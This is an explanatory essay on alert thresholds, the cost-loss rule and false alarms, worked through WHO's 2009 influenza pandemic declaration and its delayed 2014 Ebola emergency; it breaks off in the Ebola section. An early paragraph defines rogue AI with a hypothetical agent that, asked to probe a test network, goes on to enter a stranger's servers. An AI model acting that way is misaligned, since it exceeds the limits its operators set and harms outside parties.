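# Alert thresholds and false alarms in pandemic and cyber warning, and their lessons for rogue AI

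## How an alert threshold trades false alarms against missed ones

An alert threshold is the level of evidence or activity at which a warning body issues an alert or raises it a step. Weather services, health agencies, counter-terrorism centres and computer security teams all have one, though many have never written it down. Lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms, which are harmful events for which the alert came too late to help or not at all, but it increases false alarms, which are alerts after which the harm never comes.

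The World Health Organization (WHO) was accused of both overreacting and acting too late within about five years. When it declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009, critics said it had alarmed the world over a disease that proved mild for most people who caught it. When it declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, critics said it had waited for months while the epidemic grew. A lower alert threshold would have addressed the criticism over Ebola but worsened the criticism over influenza.

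People who oversee artificial intelligence now face the same choice. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands, browsing the web or sending messages. Its activity is rogue when it acts on real systems in ways that no operator or attacker instructed and that break the limits set for it. For example, an agent goes rogue if an operator asks it to probe a test network and it goes on to enter a stranger's servers. A break-in that a criminal directs an agent to carry out is an ordinary crime rather than rogue activity, because the attacker instructed it.

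### The emergency that WHO can declare

WHO's formal alarm is the public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, define it as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Only WHO's Director-General can declare one, after consulting the affected states and an Emergency Committee. The Director-General picks the committee's experts from a standing roster, and at least one should be a nominee of an affected state. The committee advises on whether the event is a PHEIC, when it has ended, and what countries should do in the meantime.

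A declaration leads to temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice on matters such as screening travellers or isolating patients. Under the amended rules, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), these recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. This is a stand-down rule, a stated condition or date for ending an alert. It applies to the advice but not to the PHEIC itself. The amendments also created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

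The definition of a PHEIC sets no numerical threshold, so the Director-General has to judge how much evidence is enough, and the evidence can be thin. On 17 May 2026 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri, and two confirmed cases in Kampala with no apparent link to each other. WHO removed a further case in Kinshasa from the statement the same day, after a second test was negative. Much of the argument for the declaration was indirect. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to an outbreak much larger than the reported count. Tedros made the declaration before convening an Emergency Committee, which he noted in a briefing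 (WHO, 2026) no Director-General had done before. The committee met two days later and agreed with the declaration.

### Four outcomes

A warning body either raises an alert or does not, and the harmful event either happens or does not.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert in time** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert, or too late** | Missed alarm | Correct silence |

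A stricter threshold turns some false alarms into correct silences, but it also turns some hits into missed alarms. Both happen because the evidence that precedes a real event looks much like the evidence that precedes nothing. Scurich (2022) argues that in airport screening, the scores of dangerous and harmless passengers overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so any cut-off misclassifies some people.

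*Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* used simulations to test syndromic surveillance, which looks for unusual rises in symptoms before doctors have a diagnosis. With a threshold loose enough to give a false alarm about every 10 days, the system detected every release of one kilogram of anthrax, after 3.1 days on average, and 94 percent of releases a hundredth that size, after 3.6 days. A stricter threshold cut false alarms by three quarters, to about one every 40 days, but lowered detection to between 82 and 98 percent, depending on the size of the release. The average delay grew to 4.3 days for the large release and 5.1 for the small one.

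A warning body can also require a signal to last before it raises an alarm. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* describes a rule that sounds the alarm only if the estimated probability of an outbreak stays above the threshold for several days in a row. This prevents a single odd day from triggering an alarm, but it gives a real outbreak more time to spread before the alarm sounds.

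Only better evidence, or better use of it, reduces false alarms and missed threats at the same time. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* compares detection methods on 64 small, scattered outbreaks. An established method called EARS C2 found 85.9 percent of them at a false-alarm rate of 4.5 percent, but only 10.9 percent at a rate of 0.8 percent. A hidden Markov model, which infers from the sequence of past counts whether an outbreak is under way, found 93.8 percent at the same 0.8 percent rate. The model still did better with a looser threshold. At a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent, it found every outbreak, and about two days sooner on average.

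In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan treat accuracy and the choice of threshold as separate problems with separate remedies. Critics of a warning body often confuse the two. A body that missed an epidemic may have set its threshold too high, or it may have had a sensible threshold but poor surveillance.

### The cost-loss rule

Where should the threshold sit? Meteorologists have had an answer since the 1920s, and David Richardson of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts gives the derivation. Acting on a warning costs C, whether or not the event comes. If the event comes and nobody has acted, the loss is L. Call the probability of the event p. Acting then costs C for certain, and not acting costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, that is, when

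p > C / L.

A user should act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. Richardson stresses in *Predictability and economic value* that this threshold depends on the user, not on the forecast. He collects ratios from earlier studies, including 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.03 for drying raisins. The raisin grower should therefore cover the crop when the chance of rain exceeds 3 percent.

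Suppose that acting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50, so the right threshold is a probability of 1/50, or 2 percent. If the body raises the alarm on 50 occasions when the probability is exactly 2 percent, the event follows once on average. The body spends 50 and saves 50, so it breaks even, and at any higher probability it comes out ahead. About 49 in 50 alarms at the threshold are false even though the threshold is right, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't prove that a threshold is bad.

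Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd. Responding to an alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf costs it $600 by taking three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10 percent, and up to 90 percent of his honest alarms could be false. The villagers stopped coming when about 67 percent of his alarms had been false.

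The share of false alarms among all alarms is usually lower than among those that barely cross the threshold, because some alarms rest on strong evidence. In Roulston and Smith's simplest case, where every probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally common, a 2 percent threshold gives 49 percent false alarms. For rare events most signals are weak, so the share rises towards the 98 percent expected of alarms right at the threshold. Someone who sees only a high share of false alarms therefore cannot tell whether the threshold was low or there was a run of weak signals.

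L in the formula is the loss that acting would avoid, which may be much less than the whole loss. If the action prevents only half of a loss of 50, the threshold doubles to 4 percent. If an alert leads to no useful action, no threshold can justify it. L also depends on severity. CIDRAP's *Fineberg* reports that Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the review of WHO's response in 2009, criticized its pandemic phases for following geographic spread alone, when decisions about response also depend on severity.

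### Rare events

The base rate of an event is how often it occurs, whether or not there is a signal. People who judge a detector by its accuracy tend to forget the base rate.

When an event is rare, even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms, because quiet weeks far outnumber weeks with an event. Suppose an event happens in one week out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95 percent of the events and fires wrongly in 1 percent of the quiet weeks. Over 100,000 weeks, it catches 95 of the 100 events and also fires in 999 of the 99,900 quiet weeks. Of its 1,094 alarms, 95 are right, or about 9 percent.

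Such a detector may still be well worth having. If acting still has a cost of 1 and a missed event a loss of 50, an alarm means a probability of nearly 9 percent, above the 2 percent threshold for acting. A user who acts on every alarm incurs 1,094 in costs and 250 in losses from the five missed events, for a total of 1,344. A user who ignores the detector loses 50 on each of the 100 events, for a total of 5,000.

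Suppose a stricter setting makes the detector fire in only 0.1 percent of quiet weeks but catch only 60 percent of events. It then gives 60 hits and about 100 false alarms, so more than a third of its alarms are right. Acting on the alarms costs 160 and the 40 missed events cost 2,000, for a total of 2,160. An official who compared the two settings only by their share of false alarms would pick the stricter one, even though it costs more overall.

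The ranking reverses for a user with less at stake. If the loss is only 5, the loose setting costs 1,119, the strict one 360, and ignoring the detector 500. A public alert reaches both kinds of user, and no single threshold suits both. Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should publish probabilities and leave each user to apply their own ratio. A graded scale, with several alert levels, is a rougher way to do the same thing, if people know what each level means.

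### Where the rule runs out

The rule needs a probability, and a warning body may not have a good one. A weather service can use its past forecasts to correct new ones. If it rained on only half of the days given a 70 percent chance, the service can lower its 70 percent forecasts to 50 percent. WHO has no such record, because it has declared only a handful of PHEICs, over very different diseases and places. It can still use the rule to work out how unlikely the event would have to be for inaction to make sense. If the loss is 50 times the cost of acting, the chance would have to be below 2 percent. An official may be confident that the chance is higher than that without knowing whether it is 10 percent or 40.

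The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Waiting makes sense when better evidence will arrive soon and the loss can still be avoided then. In a growing epidemic, each week of delay allows some of the avoidable loss to happen.

A body that raises an alarm cannot fully control how others respond, and so cannot fully control C. It may not bear the consequences either. After the declaration of May 2026, Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people, and WHO did not bear the resulting losses. WHO also advised every other country against closing borders or restricting travel and trade, saying that such measures drive people to unmonitored crossings and can damage local economies.

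*Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) describes a similar gap in medicine, where decision makers trade misses against false alarms but often cannot or will not state the ratio of benefits to harms behind their choice. That ratio may not match the values of the people affected. A known threshold partly reveals this ratio. For example, a body that alerts only when the probability reaches 50 percent behaves as if the loss were only twice the cost of acting.

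The rule minimises average expense over many occasions, which suits a road authority that decides each winter night whether to grit the roads. It suits irreversible catastrophes less well, because no quiet years follow to bring the average down. Richardson shows that a user averse to the risk of a large loss should act at a lower probability than C/L. But some precautions are also irreversible, such as slaughtering a herd for fear of a disease that never arrives.

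The loss avoided also depends on whether people heed the alert. People respond less to alerts after many have proved false or irrelevant, and Roulston and Smith add this warning fatigue to the rule. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so 30 percent of people act on a warning issued at 30 percent. When acting costs almost nothing, the ordinary rule puts the threshold near zero, but this version puts it at about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that the UK's Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather.

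That result is only a weak argument for high thresholds because it assumes that confident forecasts are as common as weak ones. When Roulston and Smith made confident forecasts rare and the public very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold above C/L saved less than 5 percent of the expected cost, because such a public responds only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. They also concede that the real relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

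### Judging an alarm afterwards

The table of four outcomes has no cell for an event that the alert prevented. If people act on an alert and prevent the harm, the record shows an alert with no event after it, so a successful alarm later looks like a false one. This is called the preparedness paradox. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as a case of exaggeration. Governments helped avert that disaster by agreeing to phase out the chemicals responsible.

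The paradox can also be used to excuse unnecessary precautions. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the "Y2K bug", the risk that computers which stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Little broke, and Quiggin (2005) concluded in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was spent on work that was unproductive or at least misdirected. A quiet outcome can mean either that precautions averted the harm or that the harm was never coming. To tell which, one has to look at places that had the same exposure and did less about it. If little broke there too, the precautions elsewhere probably achieved little.

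Even when an alarm has no effect on the event, the outcome is a poor guide to whether the decision was good. Suppose officials put the chance of a dangerous epidemic at 10 percent and spend 1 to avoid a loss of 50. If their estimate is exactly right, there will be no epidemic nine times in ten, and the money will have been wasted. Spending it was still a good decision, and doing nothing at the same 10 percent would have been a bad one even if no epidemic came. Psychologists call judging decisions by their results outcome bias. Hindsight bias makes it worse, because people who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was foreseeable.

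Many results together can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. If officials give an event a 10 percent chance on a hundred occasions and it happens once, they are overestimating the risk. A single result is strong evidence only when the forecast was close to certain. A false alarm counts heavily against a forecaster who gave a 95 percent chance, but hardly at all against one who gave 5 percent. This makes a body that announces only "emergency" or "no emergency" hard to assess, because outsiders cannot tell what probability it had in mind.

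The Ebola declaration of May 2026 was a hit, judged by its outcome. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that the totals had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths a week later. The evidence Tedros had on 17 May was eight positives from 13 samples, two unconnected patients in Kampala, clusters of unexplained deaths across Ituri, and a virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. The declaration would have been just as sound on that evidence if responders had then held the outbreak to a few hundred cases, though some critics would no doubt have called it an overreaction.

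It is harder to say whether the alert came late. Tedros told reporters three days afterwards that the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected the outbreak. The WHO had no evidence of the outbreak during that time, so a lower threshold would not have triggered an alert then.

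## The 2009 influenza pandemic declaration and the charge of overreaction

WHO declared its first PHEIC in April 2009, over a new influenza virus that had appeared in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June Margaret Chan, then Director-General, announced the start of an influenza pandemic. Within a year, after the virus had proved mild, European parliamentarians and medical journalists were asking whether WHO had raised the alarm too readily and whether vaccine makers had influenced the decision.

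### From the first reports to phase 6

Mexican health officials noticed small outbreaks of influenza-like illness in February and March 2009 and at first took them for the end of the winter flu season. By 6 April the community of La Gloria in Veracruz had counted 444 cases among about 2,600 people. Two children in southern California had also caught an influenza virus that local laboratories could not identify, and both recovered. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the Mexican and Californian viruses were genetically identical. They belonged to a new strain of H1N1 influenza descended from pig viruses, hence the name "swine flu". By 24 April Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths.

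The Emergency Committee met by telephone on 25 April and advised Chan that the outbreak was a PHEIC. She declared one that day. WHO had a separate six-phase scale for pandemic influenza, which the committee left at phase 3. Chan raised it to phase 4 on 27 April, after Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom had confirmed cases, and to phase 5 on 29 April, when there were 148 confirmed cases in nine countries. This chronology comes from WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of the review committee that Harvey Fineberg chaired.

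The alert phase then stayed the same for six weeks. On 5 June the Emergency Committee still thought it had too little information to raise it (Mara, 2010, *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response*). By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. On 11 June the committee unanimously advised a move to phase 6, and Chan declared the pandemic that evening. She ended both the pandemic phase and the PHEIC on 10 August 2010.

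### A scale that measured spread

WHO had published a new version of its scale on 25 April 2009, the day of the PHEIC.

| Phase | Trigger | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| **1 to 3** | An animal influenza virus infects no people (1), some people (2), or people in sporadic cases and small clusters (3) | Write and rehearse plans |
| **4** | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Contain the outbreak at its source |
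| **5** | Sustained community outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans, and others get ready |
| **6** | The same in at least one country of another WHO region | As in phase 5 |

None of these triggers depends on how ill people become. A new influenza virus that caused nothing worse than a cold could trigger phase 6 if it spread through communities in two of WHO's six regions. Keiji Fukuda, who led WHO's influenza response, told reporters shortly before the declaration that phase 6 would mean wider spread, not more serious illness.

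The phases were also poorly matched to the actions they called for. Phase 4 was meant for rapid containment, in which health workers distribute antiviral drugs widely in the affected area and isolate patients within three weeks. When Chan declared phase 4, the Emergency Committee had already advised her that containment was impossible. The move from phase 5 to phase 6 changed none of the main actions WHO recommended to countries. WHO's review committee concluded that the scale had more phases than distinct responses.

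WHO had considered severity while revising the scale. The United States already had a five-step index based mainly on the case fatality rate, the share of patients who die. Experts who advised WHO in 2008 thought that no such index would work worldwide, because severity varies with a population's health and access to care, and early data are poor. The 2009 data supported their view. Mexico at first admitted every patient to hospital to limit the spread, so its hospitalisation rate was a poor measure of how sick people were. According to Mara, Fukuda told the reviewers that WHO tried to address severity but did not delay decisions because of it.

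WHO responded by announcing severity separately from the phase. On 11 June Chan called the pandemic "moderate", but WHO had never defined the term, and no action depended on it. The phase triggered national plans, which countries had written mainly with H5N1 bird flu in mind. That virus kills about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections. Klaus Stöhr, who had run WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, later said that phase 6 was supposed to make governments start their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not".

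The declaration was correct by its own definition, because the virus was spreading around the world. But much of the public took it as a warning of mass death, and in that sense it was a false alarm.

### What the declaration set off

Several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers, some in 2006 and 2007 after the bird flu scare. The contracts would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Declaring phase 6 therefore committed public money, even though it changed little in WHO's own advice.

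France ordered 94 million doses and later cancelled 50 million. By March 2010 only 5.7 million people there had been vaccinated, and 25 million doses in stock were due to expire at the end of the year. The vaccines cost €365 million, or about €64 for each person vaccinated. These figures come from *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), which the British MP Paul Flynn wrote for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of national parliamentarians from what were then 47 countries. The United States had used less than half of the doses it bought, according to a Washington Post report from spring 2010.

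Poland refused to buy vaccine on the manufacturers' terms. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, had set aside money for a high-risk group of two million people. But the companies wanted the government to accept full responsibility for side effects and pay two to three times the price of seasonal vaccine.

The mildness of the virus was only one reason for the surplus. Governments had planned on two doses per person, but trials showed that one was usually enough. The vaccine also came late because the virus grew poorly in the chicken eggs manufacturers used to produce it. By the time supplies were ample, the public in some countries had lost interest. Many poorer countries meanwhile had little or no vaccine, although WHO eventually sent 78 million doses to 77 of them.

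### Did WHO change the definition?

For years, WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness had said that an influenza pandemic causes epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, five weeks before the declaration, WHO staff deleted that phrase without marking the change. By the next day they had added that pandemics could be mild or severe. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and former member of the assembly, argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had changed the definition. Flynn agreed that the change was real and called its timing "highly inappropriate".

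Chan based her decision on the phase criteria in WHO's formal guidelines, not on the web page. Under the 1999 guidelines, a pandemic required signs that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. The 2005 guidelines listed severity among the factors that might separate phases 3, 4 and 5, but defined phase 6 by sustained transmission in the general population. The 2009 guidelines left severity out of all the phases. WHO took 17 months to prepare them and released a draft for public comment in late 2008, months before the new virus was detected.

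Doshi concludes in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* that WHO cannot have changed its formal definition because it never had one. But he also points to a change that helps the critics, which is that the 2005 guidelines required a new subtype of influenza virus, while the 2009 guidelines required only a new mixture of genes from animal or human strains. H1N1 viruses had circulated in people for decades, so on this reading the 2009 virus could not have been a pandemic virus under the older guidelines.

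WHO had therefore loosened its criteria, but through a long revision and not to suit this virus. It had, however, used the web page for six years to tell the public that a pandemic meant catastrophe, so people had reason to take the declaration that way. Fineberg's review committee attributed the deleted phrase to expectations about H5N1, and its deletion to a routine check of web pages. Doshi attributes the deletion to a question from a CNN reporter, and notes that the phrase dated from early 2003 at the latest, when doctors knew of only 18 human cases of H5N1. The committee did criticise WHO for making the change without explanation and for being slow to admit that it had confused people.

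### Industry ties and the secret committee

The assembly endorsed Flynn's conclusions on 24 June 2010. PACE (2010), its press statement, said the affair had wasted public money and caused unjustified fear, and the assembly held that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger. Flynn complained that WHO's secrecy made it impossible to tell whether companies had bought the declaration, but he did not claim that they had. At the time, the investment bank JP Morgan expected vaccine makers to earn $7 billion to $10 billion from the pandemic.

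The most specific evidence came from *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation by the British Medical Journal (BMJ) and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. It found that Fred Hayden had written WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs in a pandemic while Roche, which makes the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), was paying him for lectures and consultancy. The guidance advised countries planning to use antivirals to stockpile them in advance. The people who wrote two other annexes also had past or current ties to drug companies. WHO disclosed none of these ties when it published the guidance, and it later refused to release the writers' declarations of interest.

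Those failings are serious, but they concern advice about drugs given five years before the declaration. Cohen and Carter found much less to criticize in the Emergency Committee that advised Chan in 2009. WHO had named only its chairman, John Mackenzie, but Cohen and Carter identified three more of its 16 members. One of them, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine maker GlaxoSmithKline during 2009. The other two had no personal conflicts.

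WHO said that it withheld the names to protect members from outside pressure. Yet it named the members of its standing vaccine committee. That committee's chairman, David Salisbury, complained that journalists had abused his colleagues over advice they had never given. According to WHO's review committee, the secrecy followed a practice meant for committees that meet for a day, and it increased suspicion because the work lasted many months. WHO published the list in August 2010. Five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, but WHO had not considered any of these serious enough to exclude anyone.

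*WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010) quotes a letter in which Chan said that commercial interests had "not for one second" entered her decisions. Fineberg's committee interviewed WHO staff, advisers and company representatives and had free access to internal documents. It found no evidence of actual or attempted commercial influence on WHO's decisions.

The timing also counts against the charge. A body that wanted to activate vaccine contracts would have had little reason to wait six weeks at phase 5. In *The classical definition of a pandemic is not elusive*, a reply to Doshi, the epidemiologist Kelly argues that WHO declared the pandemic several weeks after the virus had met the ordinary definition, a worldwide epidemic. He thinks the link between the declaration and vaccine production explains part of the delay, which would mean that the contracts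 slowed WHO down. Flynn cites reports that WHO was also under pressure from Britain, China, Japan and about a dozen other governments to be very cautious about declaring a pandemic.

Interviews and documents can reveal a bribe or an instruction more easily than a shared outlook. Influenza specialists had spent a decade preparing for a disaster, often alongside the companies that would supply the remedies, and they may have overestimated the danger without anyone pressuring them. Fineberg himself had warned, in his study with Richard Neustadt of the American swine flu scare of 1976, that expert panels tend towards "group think" and overselling. The two wanted scientists from outside the influenza field to check the reasoning. Doshi noticed that the draft of the 2011 report asked only for an "appropriate spectrum of expertise", with no mention of general practitioners or health economists.

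Critics also doubted the review's independence. WHO had appointed the review committee, and Cohen and Carter counted 13 of its 29 original members on the roster from which WHO picks its Emergency Committees. One of the 29, Mackenzie, was reviewing his own advice, and he resigned before the committee finished. The final report does criticize WHO, listing more than a dozen shortcomings in its response, but on commercial influence readers have to rely largely on the report's account of documents they cannot see.

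### How many people died

By August 2010, countries had reported about 18,500 deaths with a laboratory-confirmed infection. This count is not directly comparable to the 250,000 to 500,000 deaths a year that WHO then attributed to seasonal influenza, because the seasonal figure is a statistical estimate of all influenza deaths, while the pandemic figure covers only people who tested positive.

Many victims were never tested, especially in poor countries. Africa had five active national influenza laboratories when the pandemic began. From July 2009 WHO no longer required countries to test and report every case. When WHO stopped publishing death totals, two of its regions had sent no new figures for months. Influenza also kills indirectly, through bacterial pneumonia or heart failure, sometimes after the virus has become undetectable.

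Fatimah Dawood of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range 152,000 to 575,000). They multiplied the share of people who fell ill by the share of patients who died, and adjusted the result upwards for countries where respiratory disease is more often fatal. About 201,000 of the deaths were respiratory and the rest cardiovascular. In 2013 Lone Simonsen and colleagues instead measured deaths above the expected number in weekly records from about 20 countries and extrapolated to the world. They estimated 123,000 to 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009.

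By these estimates, the pandemic killed roughly as many people as an ordinary influenza season. Kelly's estimate that 0.01 to 0.03 percent of infected people died is also close to the seasonal figure. But the victims were much younger. In the United States, 87 percent of them were under 65, and the risk of death for working-age adults was 12 times that of a typical season. Calling the pandemic "mild" is accurate for most patients' illness but understates the years of life lost.

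### What Chan and governments knew in June 2009

By 18 May, Mexico had 68 deaths among 3,103 confirmed cases, or 2.2 percent, and the United States had five among 5,123, or 0.1 percent. WHO's guidelines put the fatality rate of the 1918 pandemic at 2 to 3 percent and those of 1957 and 1968 below 0.2 percent, so the virus looked as deadly as the 1918 strain in Mexico but closer to the two milder ones in the United States. These early ratios were crude. Doctors miss mild cases, which makes a new disease look deadlier than it is, but patients can take weeks to die, which makes it look less deadly.

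By June the evidence leaned towards the American figure. WHO had stated on 11 May that, outside Mexico, the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people. WHO's review committee nevertheless argued that severity was still very uncertain, and cited a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico. Of these, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those 58 died. The committee also cited an American scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, the midpoint of which proved about five times too high. The scenario dates from August 2009 and the journal article on the Mexican patients from October, so Chan had neither in June, which weakens them as support for her decision. The committee's own rule was that criticism should rest only on what people knew at the time, and a defence of the decision should meet the same standard.

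Even so, Chan had little choice about declaring phase 6. The criteria required sustained community outbreaks in a second region, and by 11 June the virus was plainly causing them. She could have delayed further only by ignoring her own organisation's rules in the middle of an emergency. If the alert was wrong, the fault was in the scale, which did not distinguish mild viruses from lethal ones.

Governments had to make the expensive decision, whether to buy vaccine, without waiting for better evidence, because the first vaccine took about five months to arrive. A government that delayed its order until September, when the southern winter had shown how the virus behaved, might have had none until February. Suppose that vaccine would have prevented 10,000 French deaths in a severe pandemic and that the government valued preventing each one at €1 million, making the avoidable loss €10 billion.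 France's final bill was €365 million, so the cost-loss rule favours buying if the chance of a severe pandemic exceeds about 3.7 percent, or 7.3 percent at twice the price. The loss figures are invented, but no one could confidently have put the chance below either threshold in June 2009.

The rule doesn't justify every contract. France ordered enough vaccine to give 47 million people two doses each, and it saved a large sum only because manufacturers later let it cancel doses. A smaller first order, with an option to buy more, would have lowered the cost of a false alarm and kept most of the protection.

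WHO's conduct after June is harder to defend. Stöhr said that WHO failed over the summer to read the signs from the southern hemisphere. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people understand risk, told the BMJ investigators that WHO kept to its estimate of two billion likely cases even after the winter in Australia and New Zealand had suggested far fewer. WHO also stopped its routine press conferences on the pandemic after declaring phase 6, just as the pandemic's severity was becoming clearer. The scale had no rule for lowering the alert if the disease proved mild. An alert could leave phase 6 only when cases fell, so the highest level stayed in place for 14 months.

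Fukuda said in his defence that he would rather see a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little. That was a good reason to order vaccine in the summer of 2009, but a poor one for staying at the highest alert level well into 2010. The preparedness paradox is also a weak excuse, because most of the vaccine came too late to have made the pandemic mild.

### The scale since 2009

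The critics disagreed about the remedy. Doshi argued that the word "pandemic" has to imply severity, because otherwise governments have no reason to plan for pandemics separately from ordinary influenza. Kelly wanted to keep defining a pandemic by worldwide spread but add a severity index, so that a declaration alone would no longer activate vaccine orders. Fineberg's committee was closer to Kelly. It recommended reducing the six phases to three, still defining a pandemic by its spread, and having WHO measure the severity of every influenza epidemic so that officials would have practice before the next pandemic.

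WHO replaced the six phases with four (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) in interim guidance in 2013, and finalised the new system in 2017. It now asks each government to act on its own risk assessment rather than on the global phase, and it treats the phase, the PHEIC and the declaration of a pandemic as three separate matters. A mild virus can still lead to the pandemic phase, but that phase should not by itself trigger a national plan written for a lethal virus.

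In 2017 WHO also introduced the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment. Under it, national health agencies rate influenza on how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people, and how heavily it burdens health services and society. They compare each measure with thresholds taken from their own past seasons, including in ordinary winters. This addresses one of the main problems of 2009, when many countries had no baseline for judging the new virus. Early data will still be incomplete, so the first ratings in a new pandemic will be rough.

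The influenza phases and severity ratings are guidance. Two alarms have legal standing, the PHEIC and, since the amended regulations took effect in September 2025, the pandemic emergency. Wide spread alone isn't enough for a pandemic emergency. In June 2009 WHO judged that hospitals in most countries were coping, so under today's rules the H1N1 outbreak would probably have remained a PHEIC.

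## The late Ebola emergency declaration of 2014

Margaret Chan was still WHO's Director-General when Ebola broke out in West Africa, and this time critics accused her of waiting too long. She declared a PHEIC on 8 August 2014, four and a half months after a laboratory identified the virus. By then countries had reported almost 1,800 cases and nearly 1,000 deaths.

### From the first patient to the declaration

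The first known patient was an 18-month-old boy named Émile, who fell ill in the Guéckédou prefecture of southern Guinea on 26 December 2013. Local health officials suspected cholera or Lassa fever, both common there. According to *Learning from Ebola Virus*, Guinea's health ministry asked WHO and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for help on 13 March 2014. Eight days later a laboratory in Lyon identified the Zaire strain of Ebola, the deadliest. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March.

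| Date | Event | Cases so far | Deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **24 March 2014** | WHO officials hold an urgent telephone conference | 111 | 79 |
| **17 June** | Four days before MSF calls the epidemic out of control | 528 | 337 |
| **8 August** | Chan declares a PHEIC | almost 1,800 | nearly 1,000 |
| **18 September** | The UN Security Council calls the outbreak a threat to peace | 5,357 | 2,630 |
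| **15 October** | WHO publishes an update | 8,997 | 4,493 |
| **29 March 2016** | Chan ends the PHEIC | more than 28,000 | more than 11,000 |

These counts include suspected cases. The March figures come from Honigsbaum's *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (2017), the September figures from Swissinfo's *Ebola Is Katrina Moment for WHO’s Chan Hobbled by Budget*, the October figures from *From isolation to revival*, and the final toll from the Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015).

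On 31 March MSF said that it had never seen Ebola scattered so widely across a country. WHO disagreed in public. Its spokesman Gregory Hartl told reporters in early April that "this outbreak isn't different from ...", according to an Associated Press (AP) investigation carried by CBS News, *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. On Twitter he asked whether people wanted to disrupt a country's economic life over 130 suspected and confirmed cases. Yet on 8 April other WHO officials told a press conference that this was one of the most challenging Ebola outbreaks they had ever faced.

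For a few weeks Hartl seemed to be right. Reported cases fell from mid-April, and Liberia reported no new ones in May. Guinea's health minister told WHO's annual assembly that the outbreak was essentially under control. But many families were hiding their sick, because they distrusted the foreign medical teams and had heard rumours about what happened inside the treatment units. One sign of this was that MSF's staff in Guéckédou were admitting only a handful of patients, who arrived close to death. Armand Sprecher, an MSF physician, later said that when an outbreak is really ending, treatment units admit many patients but few turn out to have Ebola.

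In late May Sierra Leone reported its first cases. By 10 June the region had counted 440 cases, passing the Ebola outbreak record of 425 set in Uganda in 2000. On 21 June MSF declared the epidemic out of control, and Honigsbaum writes that WHO officials accused it of causing "unnecessary panic". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) activated its emergency operations centre on 9 July, as CTV News reported. On 20 July Patrick Sawyer, a Liberian-American, collapsed at Lagos airport and set off an outbreak in Nigeria. Ten days later MSF's president, Joanne Liu, told Chan that she had the authority to declare an emergency and needed to use it. The Emergency Committee met for the first time on 7 August, and Chan made the declaration the next day.

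### What WHO officials wrote to one another

Chan said in early 2015 that Sawyer's flight had been the first sign of a possible global emergency. But *Emails*, the AP investigation (Cheng and Satter, 2015), found that her staff had raised the possibility in early June 2014.

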